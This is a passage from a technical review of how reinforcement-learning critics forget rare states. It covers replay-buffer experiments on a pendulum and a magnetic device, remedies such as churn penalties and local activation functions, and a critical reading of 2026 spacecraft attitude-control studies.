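| Too low by 26 at every angle | 7.97 | −26.0 | 1.3 |
| Exact at 2.8 rad, tangent at 2.52 rad | 34.0 | 0 | −19.4 |

The critic that predicts the value exactly at 2.8 radians has the largest TD error of the four. The first and third critics make the same prediction there and have the same value error, but their TD errors differ by a factor of five.

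The three critics would also affect a controller differently. The third critic has the correct slope everywhere, so an actor or planner that uses it to compare angles makes the right choices. The tangent critic still ranks smaller angles as better, but its slope at 2.8 radians is 3.0, while the true slope is 24.3. If the cost also included torque, the tangent critic would give the benefit of turning back about an eighth of its proper weight relative to the torque, and the constant critic would give it no weight.

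## Experiments on small systems: what a critic loses between early and late training

A critic can predict the value of a state well early in training and predict the value of the same state badly later. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated systems, such as a pendulum or a steel ball on a track, because researchers can train a controller on them dozens of times and compare the runs.

### How an update in one state changes predictions in another

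As an actor improves, its data cover a narrower range of states, and reducing exploration narrows that range further. At first the program adds strong random noise to the actor's commands, which spreads the samples over much of the state space. Programmers later reduce the noise because random commands wear out or damage a real machine. A replay buffer delays the narrowing but doesn't prevent it, because the usual kind, once full, overwrites its oldest transition with each new one.

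Missing data would do no harm if the critic simply kept its old predictions, as a lookup table would. In a neural network, however, all predictions share the same weights, so an update that corrects one of them moves others too. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the change at a pair $(\bar x,\bar u)$ after an update at $(x,u)$ as

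$$\Delta \hat Q(\bar x,\bar u) \;\approx\; \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_w \hat Q(\bar x,\bar u)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_w \hat Q(x,u)$$

with $\alpha$ the step size, $\delta$ the TD error at $(x,u)$ and $w$ the weights. The product of the two gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how far the two predictions depend on the same weights. If the change brings the other prediction closer to the truth, researchers speak of generalisation, and if it makes it worse, of interference. Catastrophic forgetting is what happens when interference piles up and no data from $\bar x$ arrive to undo it.

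The formula also implies that a critic with no TD error left in its data would stop changing, but critics seldom reach that point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data change with the policy and that bootstrapped targets move whenever the network does. Most programs compute the targets from a target network, which is a slowly updated copy of the critic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, this slows the drift without eliminating it.

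The vehicle from the earlier example, which turns about one axis, has a true value of $4.338\,\theta^2$. Suppose its critic is very crude, a straight line $w_0 + w_1\theta$. Training first fits the line to true values at angles spread evenly from 0 to 2.8 radians. Later, when the controller works well, training fits it only to angles from 0 to 0.35 radians.

| Training angles | Prediction at 0.2 rad (true value 0.17) | Prediction at 2.8 rad (true value 34.0) |
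|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.8 rad | −3.2 | 28.3 |
| 0 to 0.35 rad | 0.22 | 4.2 |

The later critic is far better near the target, where the earlier one predicted a negative cost. But its prediction at 2.8 radians has dropped from 28 to 4, although the updates that caused the drop used no samples from there. The drop follows from the kernel, since an update that raises this critic's prediction at 0.35 radians by 0.01 raises the one at 2.8 radians by 0.018. A real network is much more flexible than a line, so it might forget less, but measuring how much less would require experiments.

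### A pendulum that could no longer swing the other way

De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) ran what is still the most thorough experiment, in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*. They trained controllers for a simulated pendulum and a simulated magnetic positioning device, with 50 training runs per configuration. The pendulum starts out hanging down, and a motor has to swing it up and balance it. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller must first swing it to one side to build up momentum. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity.

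Each episode lasted four seconds at 50 decisions per second, so a buffer of 10,000 transitions held the last 50 episodes. The exploration noise fell from its maximum in the first episode to 10% of that by episode 500 and stayed there. The learning method was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which the actor follows the slope of the critic's prediction, much as in ADHDP. The critic had about 3,800 weights and the actor about 2,750, which is tiny by current standards.

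De Bruin and colleagues scored each episode by its reward, scaled so that a random controller gets 0 and a nearly optimal controller, computed from the exact equations of motion, gets 1. With the ordinary buffer, the average score on the pendulum fell as exploration decreased. With a buffer that kept every transition and replayed those with large TD errors more often, training reliably found a nearly optimal controller.

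They plotted the critic and the actor of one run at three points in training. At episode 100, the buffer held episodes 51 to 100, which included samples from much of the state-action space. The critic therefore had training data for most of the plotted surface, and the actor could swing the pendulum up in either direction, though it favored one.

By episode 390, the samples were concentrated around the preferred route. Further updates had refined the swing in that direction but had also changed both networks in other states, where the buffer no longer held data to correct them. The actor could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way.

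Both directions earn the same reward, so the preference between them is unstable, and soon afterwards it flipped several times in rapid succession. Each flip took the pendulum through states on which the critic had not trained for a while and quickly filled the small buffer with different data. By episode 507 the actor couldn't balance the pendulum at all. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the actor was following inaccurate slopes from the critic in those states. Liu and colleagues give a related explanation for the TD-error spike in a spacecraft run, where the states had become unlike those of early training.

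The explanation is plausible, but the plots demonstrate a loss in the actor. An actor is also a network with shared weights, and it could forget how to swing left even with a perfect critic. The plots include the TD errors of the stored samples but no comparison of the critic with true values, which would have taken little compute. Because the simulation was deterministic, the value error across the whole state space could have been measured by starting the pendulum from each point of a grid, running the current actor, and comparing the sum of discounted rewards with the critic's estimate.

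*Zero Collapse* (2026) compares a critic with reference values for one training run on a bidding task. The reference value jumped from about 10 for bids below a threshold to about 15 just above it, but the critic's values dropped sharply at that point, so the critic ranked the worse action above the better one. This error was not a case of forgetting, but the example shows how such a comparison can identify the specific error that misleads an actor, which a falling reward cannot do.

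### Adding random samples

To test whether the narrowing of the data caused the decline, de Bruin and colleagues replaced the state or action in some transitions with a random one before storing them in the buffer. They used the exact equations to calculate the resulting next state and reward. They varied the replacement rate from 5% to 100% and tested buffers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions.

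On the pendulum, replacing some of the samples with ones that had either a random state or a random action made training much more stable, especially with small buffers. This is much stronger evidence than the plots of a single run, because the experimenters changed only the data. However, they measured reward, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came through the critic and how much through the actor, which trained on the same samples.

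The effect depended on the learning method. De Bruin and colleagues repeated the test with a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no actor and picks whichever of 15 fixed motor voltages has the best predicted value. Random samples improved DDPG but seemed to make DQN worse. A DQN critic only has to rank the best action first in the states that matter, and they suspect that predicting the value of every action in every state took up capacity it needed for those states. DDPG's actor uses the slope of the critic with respect to the action, and that slope depends more on the critic's overall shape.

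When the program refreshed the random samples only occasionally, some of them became very old. This hurt performance on the pendulum only if the samples combined random actions with states that an earlier policy had visited.

### A ball that needed narrow data

The second device has four electromagnets under a 14-centimetre track. The controller sets their currents to bring a steel ball to a fixed position and hold it there. The results were nearly the opposite of the pendulum's, although the task looks about as simple and the state again has only two numbers, position and velocity.

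Training on recent data gave the best final performance. The full buffer, with its emphasis on large TD errors, did significantly worse. Random states also significantly reduced performance, while a carefully chosen proportion of random actions slightly improved stability and learning speed.

De Bruin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the force on the ball varies. The force is proportional to the squared currents but changes sharply and nonlinearly with position, reversing direction as the ball passes over a magnet. A critic can therefore generalise easily across actions but only with difficulty across positions. To hold the ball precisely, it has to be very accurate around the target, and fitting all the other positions as well reduces that accuracy. The straight-line critic is an extreme case of the same conflict. When trained on all angles, it predicted −3.2 where the true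 value was 0.17.

Larger networks, with about 123,000 weights each, roughly 30 to 40 times as many as before, learned better from the full buffer than the small networks did. However, they still did worse than small and large networks trained on recent data. A shortage of weights therefore cannot be the only problem. Another may be the time that training spends fitting irrelevant states. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) derives a trade-off of this general kind for replay, in a bound on the error of policy evaluation. Sampling the buffer uniformly gives the lowest statistical error in the long run, while favouring coverage can bring the critic close to its own limit in fewer updates.

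The magnetic task is good evidence that broad data can reduce performance in ordinary operation, but it does not show that narrow data are safe. The ball started every episode at rest in the same position, as did the pendulum. Large critic errors at the far end of the track would therefore not have lowered the score unless the ball went there. De Bruin and colleagues make a similar point about replaying samples with large TD errors, which evens out accuracy across the states. This is undesirable if the controller will face the same starting conditions as in training, but may be desirable if it will face a wider range.

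The advantage of recent data also depended on the decision rate. When the rate rose from 50 to 200 decisions per second, the buffer of recent data went from the best choice for the magnetic task to the worst. At a higher rate, each action has less effect before the next one replaces it, so actions are harder for the critic to distinguish and varied actions in the data become more useful. A buffer of fixed size also covers less time.

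### Which old transitions to keep

Without an accurate model of a real machine, engineers can't generate synthetic samples for it, so they have to choose which real ones to keep. In papers from 2015 and 2016, de Bruin's group had already reported that good controllers could deteriorate when the training data changed. One of their early remedies chose which samples in the buffer to overwrite so that the rest stayed spread out over states and actions. It required estimating the density of the samples, which takes too much computation for all but small problems.

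The 2018 study compared rules that store only some of the transitions. The simplest, reservoir sampling, stores the $i$-th transition with probability $C/i$, where $C$ is the size of the buffer, and replaces a random older one. At every moment, each transition seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. After 400,000 transitions, a buffer of 10,000 would still hold about 500 from the first 100 episodes. On the pendulum, this worked as well as keeping every transition. Since the buffer was no larger than the ordinary one, the result suggests that the ordinary buffer failed because it lacked old data, rather than because it was too small.

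Another rule keeps transitions with strong exploration noise because they become scarce later. It improved stability on the pendulum but slightly lowered the best performance reached. The third rule keeps transitions with large TD errors. It therefore discards samples from regions that the critic currently predicts well, and if the predictions there get worse later, the samples needed to correct them are gone. Sensor noise also inflates TD errors. In a noisy version of the pendulum, retaining and replaying samples by TD error selected transitions with about 17% more noise in the position reading than the exploration rule with uniform replay did.

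On six simulated robots with constant exploration, the choice of rule mattered much less than on the pendulum. The ordinary buffer and reservoir sampling gave rather similar results except when the buffer was very small, as one would expect if fading exploration caused the trouble on the pendulum. However, there were few runs, and the best results came from buffers that held only part of the data.

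Saving only a few transitions can cause a separate problem, which Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) describe in *Endpoint Replay*. If the buffer holds a transition from $x$ to $x'$ but none that starts at $x'$, the target contains a prediction at $x'$ that is never trained and drifts with the updates made elsewhere. They call such targets unanchored. The missing state has the same effect as $s_1$ in the two-state example of Fujimoto and colleagues, except that here it is missing because the program discarded it.

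Their solution is to save every tenth state of a trajectory and link each one to the next:

$$\left(x_t,\,u_t\right)\;\rightarrow\;\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\;+\;\gamma^{10}\,\hat Q(x_{t+10},u_{t+10})$$

where $r$ is the reward. The state at the end of one saved link is the start of the next, so every prediction used as a target also receives training.

Panahi and colleagues measured value error directly, which few of these studies do. They took 1,000 transitions from a fixed, well-trained policy in Pinball, a game of steering a ball around obstacles, and trained a critic on all of them for 1,000 updates. They then cut the data to about 100 transitions, either isolated or linked, and kept training. For the states used in the targets, they compared the critic's predictions with the returns that followed in the recorded games. Over 100 runs, the critic learned the correct values from linked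 transitions but diverged on isolated ones. In a further test the policy kept learning, so the recorded returns only roughly indicated the true values. After the switch to a small buffer, the error rose at first for all methods, then fell with linked transitions and kept growing with isolated ones. The game score worsened as the error grew.

Reservoir sampling also saves isolated transitions. It worked well on the pendulum but poorly in Pinball and in Atari video games, probably because of sample density. The pendulum has two state variables, and 10,000 samples cover them so closely that nearly every next state has a close neighbour in the buffer. Pinball has four state variables, for position and velocity in two dimensions, and its store of old transitions held at most 900 samples. An attitude controller has at least six, three for orientation and three for angular velocity, so a few scattered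 samples from tumbles would cover its states sparsely, more as in Pinball than on the pendulum.

The Atari tests measured only scores. With a tenth of the usual storage, the linked buffer beat the full-size buffer in 6 of 12 games, tied in one and did slightly worse in 5. With a fiftieth, it did at least as well in 5 games. As a remedy for rare states, the method has two drawbacks. It compresses a long window of recent experience without selecting for rarity, so a tumble still drops out eventually. It also gives better-than-expected outcomes more weight than worse ones, to offset the poor decisions of older policies, and this makes the critic too optimistic in systems with strong random disturbances. Panahi and colleagues say the method in its current form does not suit such systems.

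### Making the critic change less

A designer can also try to limit how much each update changes the network's output on inputs outside the current training batch, instead of keeping more data. Tang and Berseth call this change churn. They cite an earlier finding that, in a common variant of DQN, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. In actor-critic methods, churn in the critic changes the slopes that the actor follows, churn in the actor changes the targets on which the critic trains, and the two can amplify each other.

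Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the critic's training loss,

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(\bar x,\bar u)\in B}\left(\hat Q_t(\bar x,\bar u)-\hat Q_{t-1}(\bar x,\bar u)\right)^2$$

where $B$ is a second batch from the buffer and $\hat Q_{t-1}$ the critic before the last update. This clearly reduced churn, and it improved the scores of DQN-type learners in simplified Atari games. For TD3 and SAC, two standard actor-critic methods for continuous control, steadying the critic improved returns only slightly, while the equivalent penalty on the actor often helped more. Tang and Berseth suspect that the target network already does part of the work for the critic.

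The churn experiments measured changes in predictions and returns, not value errors. A critic with low churn can still be bad, because a critic that never changes has no churn. The penalty also draws its reference states from the training buffer, so once the last tumble has left the buffer, the penalty no longer keeps the predictions for tumbling from changing.

Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, change the network itself. They start from the same product of gradients and ask what would make it vanish for dissimilar states. For a linear critic, it is enough that each state activates only a few features. In a network with one trainable hidden layer, the product has a second term that contains the slopes of the units. A tanh unit, for instance, can output 0 in a state and still have its steepest slope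 there, so an update elsewhere can change the prediction. Both the outputs and the slopes therefore have to be 0 for most inputs, which the bell-shaped function

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{h}{1+|z/a|^d}$$

achieves if $d$ is large enough. It has height $h$, a width set by $a$ and nearly flat tails. In the limit of very large $d$, they prove that the product is exactly 0 for two inputs that lie far enough apart in the view of every hidden unit.

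Lan and colleagues trained networks on 200 points of a sine curve, presented once each from left to right, and then measured the error over the whole curve. The mean squared error was about a hundred times lower with elephant units than with ReLU, tanh and other common choices. When they changed the target value at a single point of a learned curve, the ReLU network's entire curve shifted, while the elephant network's curve changed mostly near that point.

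The reinforcement learning experiments measured returns and gradient overlap. DQN was trained on four small tasks with replay buffers from 10,000 transitions down to 32. As the buffer shrank, performance stayed high with elephant units and dropped significantly with all the other units. Elephant units also helped in ten Atari games with a buffer of a million transitions. The best width differed about tenfold between two of the games, and there is no principled way to choose it yet.

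Local units preserve old predictions but help little in states that training never reached. In a one-layer critic of the type used in the proof, a state outside the active band of every unit gets a prediction close to 0, which is as dangerous for a tumbling satellite as reversion to the training average. An elephant critic might therefore keep accurate predictions for an early tumble and still be useless in a slightly different one. The near-zero prediction follows from the formula, not from a test, and more layers or a constant term in the output would change it.

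*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) comes close to recommending the opposite. It defines stiffness as the normalised product of two states' loss gradients, and treats low stiffness as a symptom of memorisation because learning about one state then does not help with others. In video games with many different levels, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose. The paper's method trains the critic less often than the actor but on more data each time, and between those sessions it penalises any change in the critic's outputs. This raised stiffness and improved scores on both familiar and new levels.

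The two recommendations fit different problems. An update in one state should influence others when values follow a common pattern, as they do on the symmetric pendulum, provided the data stay varied enough to correct it. If values change abruptly with position, as they do over the magnets, an update is more likely to interfere with the values of distant states. An attitude controller probably needs some of both approaches, because its costs follow a smooth pattern near the target and a different one once the actuators saturate.

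Moon and colleagues compared predicted with true values only at the initial states of the levels. Delayed training kept the predicted rewards below the true ones early on and let them catch up later. Initial states are among the most frequently visited, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Forgetting and the ability to learn again

A critic that has forgotten how much reward a fall loses could in principle relearn this when a fall occurs, if it still learns quickly, but networks can also lose the ability to learn quickly. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of plasticity as increasing difficulty in updating predictions in response to new information, and lists it among the causes of instability in deep reinforcement learning.

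Loss of plasticity is a different fault from forgetting, and fixing one may not help with the other. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced loss of plasticity to a collapse in activity, with only a tiny fraction of the network's units still producing any output. Replacing ReLU units with a variant that also passes on the negative part of the signal eased the problem, but the network still overwrote what it had learned earlier.

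The two faults may still share a cause. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that plasticity loss, rising churn and a decline in the rank of the matrix of gradient products occur together. A low rank means that the gradients for different states have become nearly parallel, so the network can hardly change one prediction without changing the others. Reducing churn improved average returns in most of 24 test environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* starts from the same explanation and adds a pathway without trainable weights beside the usual trainable one.

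These experiments train a network on a sequence of different tasks and score how well it learns each new one, so they don't measure what it retains about a rare state within a single task. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) comes closer to measuring this because it cycles DQN learners through the same tasks repeatedly. Repetition can expose forgetting that a single pass hides. Similarly, what the pendulum's critic had lost became harmful only when the preferred direction changed and the pendulum had to use the neglected half of its state space again. A satellite that points steadily for months and then tumbles would put its critic through one very long cycle like this.

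## Inspecting failed training runs: the spacecraft attitude studies of 2026

When a controller fails in a simulator, researchers can have a complete record of its states, predictions and network weights. In March 2026, Liu, Guo and Gill released three studies in which they searched such records for the causes of failure. In one study, they found a spike in TD error at large attitude errors and high rotation rates, and interpreted it as a sign that the critic generalises poorly to those states. The spike is consistent with that interpretation, but the cost function, the rule for ending an episode and the loss of control itself could each have produced a similar one.

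### The vehicle and the learning program

The intended use is removing space debris. A servicing spacecraft grips a dead satellite with robotic arms and then has to steady the combined vehicle, whose mass distribution nobody knows exactly. Liu and colleagues simulate the easiest version of this task. The arms are locked, the dead satellite is passive, and the two spacecraft move as one rigid body with no disturbances acting on it. The learning program never receives the inertia matrix, but the matrix stays the same throughout, with moments of inertia between 0.8 and 1.0 kg·m².

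Each of the 100 training episodes begins from the 20° start described earlier and lasts up to 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, with a torque limit of 0.5 N·m. If the attitude error reaches 2.8 radians or the rotation rate reaches 8 radians per second, the program ends the episode early and adds a penalty of 300.

ADHDP updates the actor and the critic at every step. It computes the actor's gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the critic to the torque, and then from the torque to the actor's weights. The basic form has no replay buffer or second copy of the critic, so it needs little enough memory and computation to run during operation.

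The task isn't hard for a conventional controller. In the companion study on critic loss landscapes, Liu and colleagues first steadied a similar vehicle with proportional-derivative (PD) control, which sets the torque from the current angle and rotation rate with two fixed gains. It brought the vehicle to rest within 100 seconds, using no more than 0.1 N·m. When ADHDP fails on such a vehicle, the cause must be the learning or its settings.

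### Four plots of a training run

The first plot is the critic match loss landscape. A critic has far too many weights to draw, so Liu and colleagues save the weights at the end of every episode and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the saved points vary most. The two leading directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, span a plane. For each point on that plane they rebuild the critic and compute

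$$L(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\hat Q(x_t,u_t;\,w+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2)-y_t\right)^2$$

where $w$ is a reference set of weights and $y_t$ the TD target recorded for sample $t$. The result is a surface over the plane, and the saved weights trace a path across it.

The targets stay fixed while the weights vary, because otherwise the surface would move at every point. The height therefore measures only how well a critic matches old targets, which earlier predictions helped to produce. A critic at the bottom of a smooth valley can still have large value errors.

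A second surface shows the same for the actor. Its height is the average cost that the final critic predicts for the actor's choices in a fixed set of states. The third plot shows the main direction of change in the actor's weights against time and TD error.

The fourth plot, the state-TD map, is the most relevant to rare states. The program stores the state and the TD error every few steps. Principal component analysis reduces each state to a single coordinate, and the plot shows the TD error against that coordinate. For the basic version of ADHDP, the errors are relatively small along most of the axis, with an extreme spike at one end.

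Liu and colleagues conclude that the critic approximates the value function fairly well in commonly visited states but fails to generalise to extreme ones, which have large attitude errors and angular velocities. They add that generalisation was harder because the states had become very different from those of early training.

The map doesn't fully support either half of that conclusion. Small TD errors in common states are weak evidence of small value errors, for the reasons given in the section on theory. Among the extreme states, a single coordinate can't distinguish a vehicle that is far off target but at rest from one that is spinning fast near its target. Liu and colleagues don't report how much each variable contributes to the coordinate or how many samples lie at each point along it, so readers can't tell how rare the states under the spike were.

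The run also differs from the pendulum experiment, in which the controller's success narrowed the range of its data before the forgetting began. This controller never worked well, and its last episode still ended in failure, so its data may have regularly included large errors until the end.

### Four versions, four failures

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the program. The second adds a target network, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current critic after each update.

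The third version adds three more techniques. Cost scaling divides all costs by 10. The Huber loss replaces the squared error $e^2$ in the critic's training with

$$L(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & |e|\le\kappa\\[2pt] \kappa|e|-\tfrac12\kappa^2 & |e|>\kappa\end{cases}$$

so that an error beyond the threshold $\kappa$ pulls on the weights with a constant force, however large it is. Target policy smoothing adds a little random noise to the next action when the program computes a target, with a standard deviation of 5% of the torque limit. This averages the critic's predictions over neighbouring torques and flattens narrow peaks. The fourth version keeps cost scaling and the Huber loss but drops the smoothing.

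| Version | TD error during training | State-TD map | Critic surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Rises fast, falls slowly, then oscillates around 1.3 | Extreme spike at one end | Steep in one direction, flat in the other |
| Target network | Steadier, but still high | Huge spike at one end | Wide shallow bowl with a long ridge |
| All stabilisers | Settles at lower values | Medium-sized peaks | Rounded, without long ridges |
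| Stabilisers without smoothing | Falls within a narrow range | Two clear but smaller peaks | Very sharp, narrow peak |

All four controllers failed. In the final episode of each, the torques stayed close to their limits and the vehicle did not settle. Liu and colleagues sensibly conclude that a small TD error does not always mean a good policy.

The smaller spikes are poor evidence that the stabilisers improved the critic's predictions in extreme states. Dividing the costs by 10 divides the TD errors of an equivalent critic by 10. Liu and colleagues do not mention converting the plotted errors back to the original units, so part of the reduction may be a change of scale. The Huber loss limits how much a large error changes the weights, which steadies training but also reduces what the critic learns from each extreme sample. Every version also clips its gradients to a maximum length of 1,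 which has a similar effect. As a result, a prediction error of 300 may change the critic no more than an error of 3.

The comparison between the first two versions is also weak because more than the target network changed. The second version also used more exploration noise, penalised large actor weights, froze the actor early in training and updated it less often afterwards. (The description gives the freeze as 30,000 steps in one sentence and 10,000 in another.) Any of these changes may explain the steadier TD errors. Only the last two versions differ in a single technique, the smoothing, and its largest effect was on the shape of the critic surface.

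Since more stable critics did not fix the controller, Liu and colleagues look for the cause in the actor. The actor's loss surface is a flat valley in the basic version. In the versions with a target network it is wedge-shaped, steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other. They argue that the updates push the actor along one dominant direction until the torque saturates, after which the controller has no corrective torque left and the vehicle drifts away. The actor's weights did move mostly along one line, which accounts for 97% of their variance in the basic version and 86% with all the stabilisers.

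Even a random walk in very many dimensions has about 61% of its variance along its first principal component, so a dominant direction alone is weak evidence of drift. The figures of 86% and 97% are well above that, so the actor probably did drift. But this doesn't rule out errors in the critic. The actor's surface consists entirely of the final critic's predictions, so a critic with the wrong slopes would make the actor's surface misleading as well.

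An actor can also stay saturated for a reason unrelated to rare states. In the companion study, the actor ends in a tanh-type function, and its update contains the factor $1-u^2$, where $u$ is the output as a fraction of its maximum. At 99% of the maximum this factor is 0.02, so updates are one fiftieth as strong as they would be at zero torque. If the actor in the main study ends in a similar function, a brief error in the critic could saturate it, and it could stay saturated long after the error was gone.

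### What the cost function alone could do

The published settings permit some arithmetic that Liu and colleagues did not carry out. The cost per step starts at 0.60, the figure from the first section. At both termination limits at once it is

$$20\sin^2(1.4)+2\times 8^2+0.1\,\|M\|^2\approx 19.4+128+0.1\approx 147$$

which is about 240 times as much. TD errors could grow by a similar factor without any loss of relative accuracy, as in the earlier example of a vehicle at rest 150° off target.

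However, the vehicle would have great difficulty reaching both limits at once. Any full turn about a fixed axis takes the attitude error through 180°, so a spinning vehicle crosses the attitude limit within one turn, but it would need nearly ten turns to reach 8 radians per second with 0.5 N·m about one axis. In a simple runaway, with full torque away from the target from the first step, the vehicle crosses the attitude limit after about 3 seconds, at only 1.6 radians per second. The cost per step is then about 25, still 41 times the starting cost.

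The penalty of 300 matters more. In Liu and colleagues' target formula, the target for the last step of such an episode is that step's cost plus the penalty, about 325, with no predicted future cost added. Suppose a critic has extrapolated the running costs perfectly but has not learned the termination rule. If the cost stayed at 25 per step, it would predict $25/0.05=500$, and its TD error would be −175. A critic that predicts 0 there has an error of +325. Both errors are much larger than any near the target attitude, though only the second critic has failed to generalise about the physics.

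One such sample could account for much of the average. An error of 325 in an episode of about 300 steps adds 1.1 to the mean, and the basic version's mean TD error settled around 1.3. This assumes that its late episodes ended in quick runaways. The state-TD map includes only every few steps, so it may also have missed many of the final ones. The termination penalty is therefore a plausible cause of the spike, but not an established one.

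The same penalty can give the learner an incentive to end the episode. If the cost stays at $c$ per step, the discounted cost after the present step is $19c$, and ending the episode replaces that sum with 300. Ending therefore has the lower cost when $c$ exceeds 15.8. The cost is this high for a vehicle at rest more than about 125° off target, because it cannot return to low-cost states within the period that the discount factor covers. Near the limit, an accurate critic would give crossing it a better value than staying just inside, and an actor that followed this critic would let the vehicle cross. Better predictions in these rare states could therefore make the controller worse unless the penalty also rose.

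### A horizon of a fifth of a second

Full torque from rest turns the vehicle by only 0.01 radians, or about 0.6°, within the critic's 0.2-second horizon. An episode can end no sooner than about 300 steps after it starts, so discounting shrinks the termination penalty from 300 to 0.00005 at the starting state, and the penalty has almost no effect on that state's value.

Good control is still possible with such a short horizon. For small angles, the optimal linear controller for the published cost and discount factor applies a torque of about 1.2 N·m per radian of attitude error and 2.9 N·m per radian per second of rotation. From the 20° start, it stays within the torque limit and reduces the error with a time constant of about 2 seconds. But it lowers the discounted cost from that start by only 3% compared with doing nothing, because nearly all the benefit comes after the horizon.

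The effect of a single action is smaller still. Suppose the vehicle is at rest, 20° off target, receives one step of torque and then coasts. The discounted future cost under no torque at all is 12.06, as worked out in the first section. One step of full torque towards the target changes it as follows:

| Contribution | Change in discounted cost |
|---|---|
| Smaller attitude error later | −0.067 |
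| Torque during the step | +0.025 |
| Rotation afterwards | +0.001 |
| Total | −0.041 |

Full torque in the wrong direction raises the cost by 0.093. The best and worst torques about this axis differ in cost by only 0.13, or 1.1% of the value. The actor has to learn the torque direction from that difference, but the critic's mean TD error is about ten times as large.

A large TD error may not affect the comparison between torques if it is the same for every torque. However, the critic must keep the remaining errors to a fraction of 1%, and its training does not specifically target this. The actor could easily choose a poor torque in the state where every episode starts. The vehicle would then go out of control, reach large attitude errors and produce high TD errors there, and the map would look the same as it does now. In that case the spike would be a consequence of the failure.

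This would also explain the flat part of the actor's surface. Even an exact critic would give an almost flat surface in the starting state, because the actor's choices hardly affect the cost within a fifth of a second. Liu and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty on torque, a different scaling of the actor's output, or an explicit penalty on torques near the limit. These could keep the actor away from saturation, but a torque penalty does not lengthen the horizon, and a large one would push the actor toward applying no torque.

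Their account of cause and effect also differs between versions. For the basic version, they write that unstable critic updates led the actor to saturate. For the version with a target network, they describe saturation first and large TD errors afterwards, in the samples collected once the torques had reached their limits. Both sequences are possible, and a map of TD errors against states cannot show which came first because it leaves out time.

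### The cart-pole comparison

The first companion study tries to explain why the same method, ADHDP, succeeds on the cart-pole but fails on a spacecraft. The cart-pole is a standard test in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top. Liu and colleagues ran ADHDP for 100 trials on the cart-pole and 300 episodes on the spacecraft. Their published comparison uses one run on each system, chosen as representative from several.

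To compare the surfaces, they shift each one so that the final critic has height zero and divide by the interquartile range of the heights. They then compute three indices, which Liu and colleagues define in the same way in the version that *Acta Astronautica* published in April 2026. Sharpness is the highest point on a small circle around the final critic:

$$\max_{\varphi}\;\tilde L\left(\alpha^*+\epsilon\cos\varphi,\;\beta^*+\epsilon\sin\varphi\right)$$

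where $\tilde L$ is the rescaled surface, $(\alpha^*,\beta^*)$ the position of the final critic and $\epsilon$ the radius. Basin area is the area of the plane on which $\tilde L$ stays below a chosen threshold. Anisotropy is the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature at the final critic, so it is high in a long narrow valley.

The cart-pole's surface is a single slope, and the weights move steadily down it, while the spacecraft's surface has two peaks and two bowls, and the weights wander from one bowl to the other. Liu and colleagues checked that this difference did not depend on the chosen plane by redrawing the surfaces along two random directions. The cart-pole's surface was still a slope, while the spacecraft's became a shallow arch with a looping path. The contrast was already visible in surfaces they drew from the middle of training.

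These checks make it credible that the two critics had different training histories, but they don't show why. The cart-pole has four state variables and one control input, while the spacecraft has six state variables and three control inputs. The cost functions and network sizes also differ. The reference data for each surface come from that system's final episode, which ended in successful balancing for the cart-pole but was cut short by loss of control for the spacecraft. Some of the difference between the surfaces may therefore reflect these outcomes rather than what caused them.

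In the spacecraft run, the critic's loss was low early in training, spiked repeatedly in the middle and ended fairly low, yet the vehicle was unstable. Anyone who looked only at the end of the loss curve might have thought the critic had converged.

### Soft actor-critic, with and without success

Because ADHDP never stabilised a spacecraft in these studies, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) used soft actor-critic (SAC) to obtain a successful case in *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. SAC trains two critics from a replay buffer and rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices. With standard settings, SAC stabilised the spacecraft. The critic's loss surface was a broad, smooth basin, and the weights settled inside it.

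| Run | Outcome | Sharpness | Basin area | Anisotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHDP, cart-pole | Balanced | 7.95 | 3.5 | 1.45 |
| ADHDP, spacecraft, attitude as three angles | Failed | 0.27 | 20.6 | 2.65 |
| SAC, spacecraft | Stabilised | 0.73 | 1,252 | 3.72 |
| ADHDP, spacecraft, attitude as a quaternion | Failed | 0.11 | No closed basin | 10.39 |

No simple rule about basins or narrow valleys fits all four runs. The failed ADHDP run with three angles has a larger basin than the successful cart-pole run and a lower anisotropy than the successful SAC run. Liu and colleagues interpret SAC's large basin as robustness and the failed run's as a set of shallow patches joined together. They could draw this distinction from the plots but not from the index. Sharpness does separate the two successes from the two failures, but four runs are too few to support a strong conclusion, especially because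 the radius and the areas are in units of network weights, which are hardly comparable between a critic with six hidden units and one with two layers of 256.

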